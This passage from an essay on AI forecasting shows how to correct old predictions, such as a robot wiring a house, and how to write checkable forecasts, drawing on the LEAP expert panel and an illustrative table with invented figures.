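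The 84% figure for the wiring task shows why the kind of task matters. It rests on the assumption that whatever made the disputed language and games tasks feasible will also help a robot electrician. That might happen if language models turn out to be good at controlling robots, but the robotics record gives little reason to assume it.

One way to widen the range is to consider how the result would change with different luck. There were only three robotics tasks, and one more or one fewer could reasonably have succeeded. This widens the range for the wiring from 23–40% to 10–65%. Language tasks tend to succeed together, as when ChatGPT accounted for five at once, so the strict count might easily have been five lower. The range for the novel then runs from about 25% to 92%.

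Someone who needs a single number for the wiring might choose 30%, which is close to the uncorrected 34%. In this case, the correction barely changes the forecast and mainly shows how little anyone should rely on it. A safety regulator who would act differently at 10% than at 65% has to prepare for both.

The calculation also has to be adjusted for the three years that have passed since the survey. In autumn 2026, only seven years of the forecast remain. If machines still can't wire a house by then, the uncorrected chance of success by 2033 falls from 34% to 25%, and the corrected range falls from 23–40% to 17–30%. These reductions assume a constant yearly chance of success. A forecaster who thinks recent progress in robotics has raised that chance should make a smaller reduction, or none.

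### Writing a forecast that people can check in 2036

Much of the difficulty in correcting old forecasts comes from information that nobody recorded at the time. LEAP, a panel of 339 experts that Murphy and colleagues describe, avoids some of this difficulty. Its members answer a new set of questions each month. For many quantities they give a 25th, a 50th and a 75th percentile, so an evaluator can check whether about half of the results fall between the 25th and the 75th. They also explain their reasons, in about 90 words on average.

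Recording individual answers matters because a median doesn't show how much experts disagree. In the first three surveys, disagreement between experts accounted for 51% of the variation in forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the rest. A quarter of the experts gave AI at least an 81% chance of solving or substantially helping to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, and another quarter gave it 30% or less. One of these groups will probably prove much closer to the truth than the median of 60%.

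Some of the panel's early forecasts already look too low. The median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, but it had passed that level by September 2026. In spring 2026 the experts expected METR's time horizon at 80% reliability to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that the Mythos preview nearly reached that level before the survey closed.

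The panel's best-known result is easy to misread because of how the question was asked. Experts considered slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI in 2030. Murphy and colleagues reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world would most closely match the rapid one. But the experts had been asked what percentage of panel members would choose each scenario at the end of 2030. Critics objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. If every expert were certain that 23% of the panel would vote for the rapid scenario and 50% for the moderate one, the rapid scenario would have no chance of winning the vote.

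The institute accepted the criticism and reworded the result to say that the average expert expects 23% of panel members to choose the rapid scenario. It had also agreed to make clear that the question is about which scenario fits best, since the world could be closest to the rapid scenario without matching all of it. Evaluators in 2030 will be able to compare the predicted votes with the real ones, but not to recover the experts' probabilities, because nobody asked for them.

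A good rule for resolving a forecast names a test that a stranger could run. LEAP's rule for artificial general intelligence instead requires more than half of its panel to agree that it exists. The 2022 tournament has a similar question, which depends on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom says that it exists by 2030. Both rules guarantee an answer, but the answer could change with the panel's membership or Bostrom's opinion. Brooks's new predictions for the decade to 2036 are even harder to settle. He says that the dexterity of robots in use will remain "pathetic compared to human hands", but people may well disagree about what counts as pathetic.

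A forecast also needs a probability. The annual State of AI Report grades its own one-year predictions and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among 69. Readers can't judge that record without knowing how confident the forecasters were in each prediction.

A forecast can be wrong because its starting figure was wrong. AI Digest gave its survey respondents a revenue figure that used OpenAI's sales from August instead of December 2024. LEAP told its experts that people used AI for about 2% of working hours, but a later version of the same research implies about 4%. A forecaster who expects a ninefold increase would predict 18% if they started from 2%, and 36% if they started from 4%. If forecasters record the starting figure and its source, an evaluator can tell whether an error came from that figure or from the growth they predicted.

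LEAP asks experts directly about some of the drivers of AI progress. The median expert expects the world's largest data centres to have 92 gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2030, compared with 36 in 2024. If AI then progresses faster than the same experts predicted, an evaluator can check whether companies built more than expected or achieved more with what they built. A forecast of algorithmic efficiency should also state how efficiency is measured, since published estimates of its growth range from less than 2x to 60x a year.

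A forecaster can give two probabilities, one that allows for every possibility and one that assumes no serious disruption. Disruption has to be defined in advance, and the definition should cover booms as well as slumps, so that evaluators can't choose which years to leave out after seeing the results.

The next table applies these rules to the wiring task, with invented figures.

| Part of the forecast | Entry, written at the end of 2026 |
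|---|---|
| Event | By 31 December 2036, a robot has wired ten new houses in a row, and each has passed the normal electrical inspection |
| Human help | Nobody touches the wiring or steers the robot, in person or remotely |
| Evidence | Inspection reports and uncut video, which three judges examine |
| If nobody tries | The judges estimate whether a leading laboratory could have done it, and report this case separately |
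| Probability for the date | 40% |
| Date for 50% | 2040 |
| Disruption | Yearly investment in robotics halves, or grows more than tenfold, within any two years: 15% likely |
| Probability without disruption, and with it | 45%, and 12% |
| Starting level | No robot has wired a whole house unaided |
| Drivers | Yearly growth in investment and in training compute, with a source for each |

The probabilities have to be consistent. If a forecaster gives an outcome a 45% chance without a disruption and a 12% chance with one, and puts the chance of a disruption at 15%, the overall forecast should be 40% (0.85 × 45% + 0.15 × 12%). If a disruption occurs, evaluators can score the 12% as well as the overall 40%, and they can see whether the forecaster had considered a disruption likely.

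Asking the same people again shows whether they are learning or just repeating the same number of years. In summer 2025, and again nine months later, LEAP asked its panel how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. These averages include only people who answered both times, so new members can't have caused the rise, as they might in AI Impacts' surveys. But most people hardly changed their forecasts, and 11% lowered theirs by more than a point.

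The wording of a forecast question has to stay the same even when researchers find a better measure. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added two ways of forecasting when AI will replace human programmers, one based on revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up programming. They had relied on METR's time horizons, but it is unclear how long a time horizon AI would need to replace programmers, or whether any length would be enough. Forecasters who make such a change can keep answering the old question alongside the new one, so that there is still an unbroken series to score in 2036.
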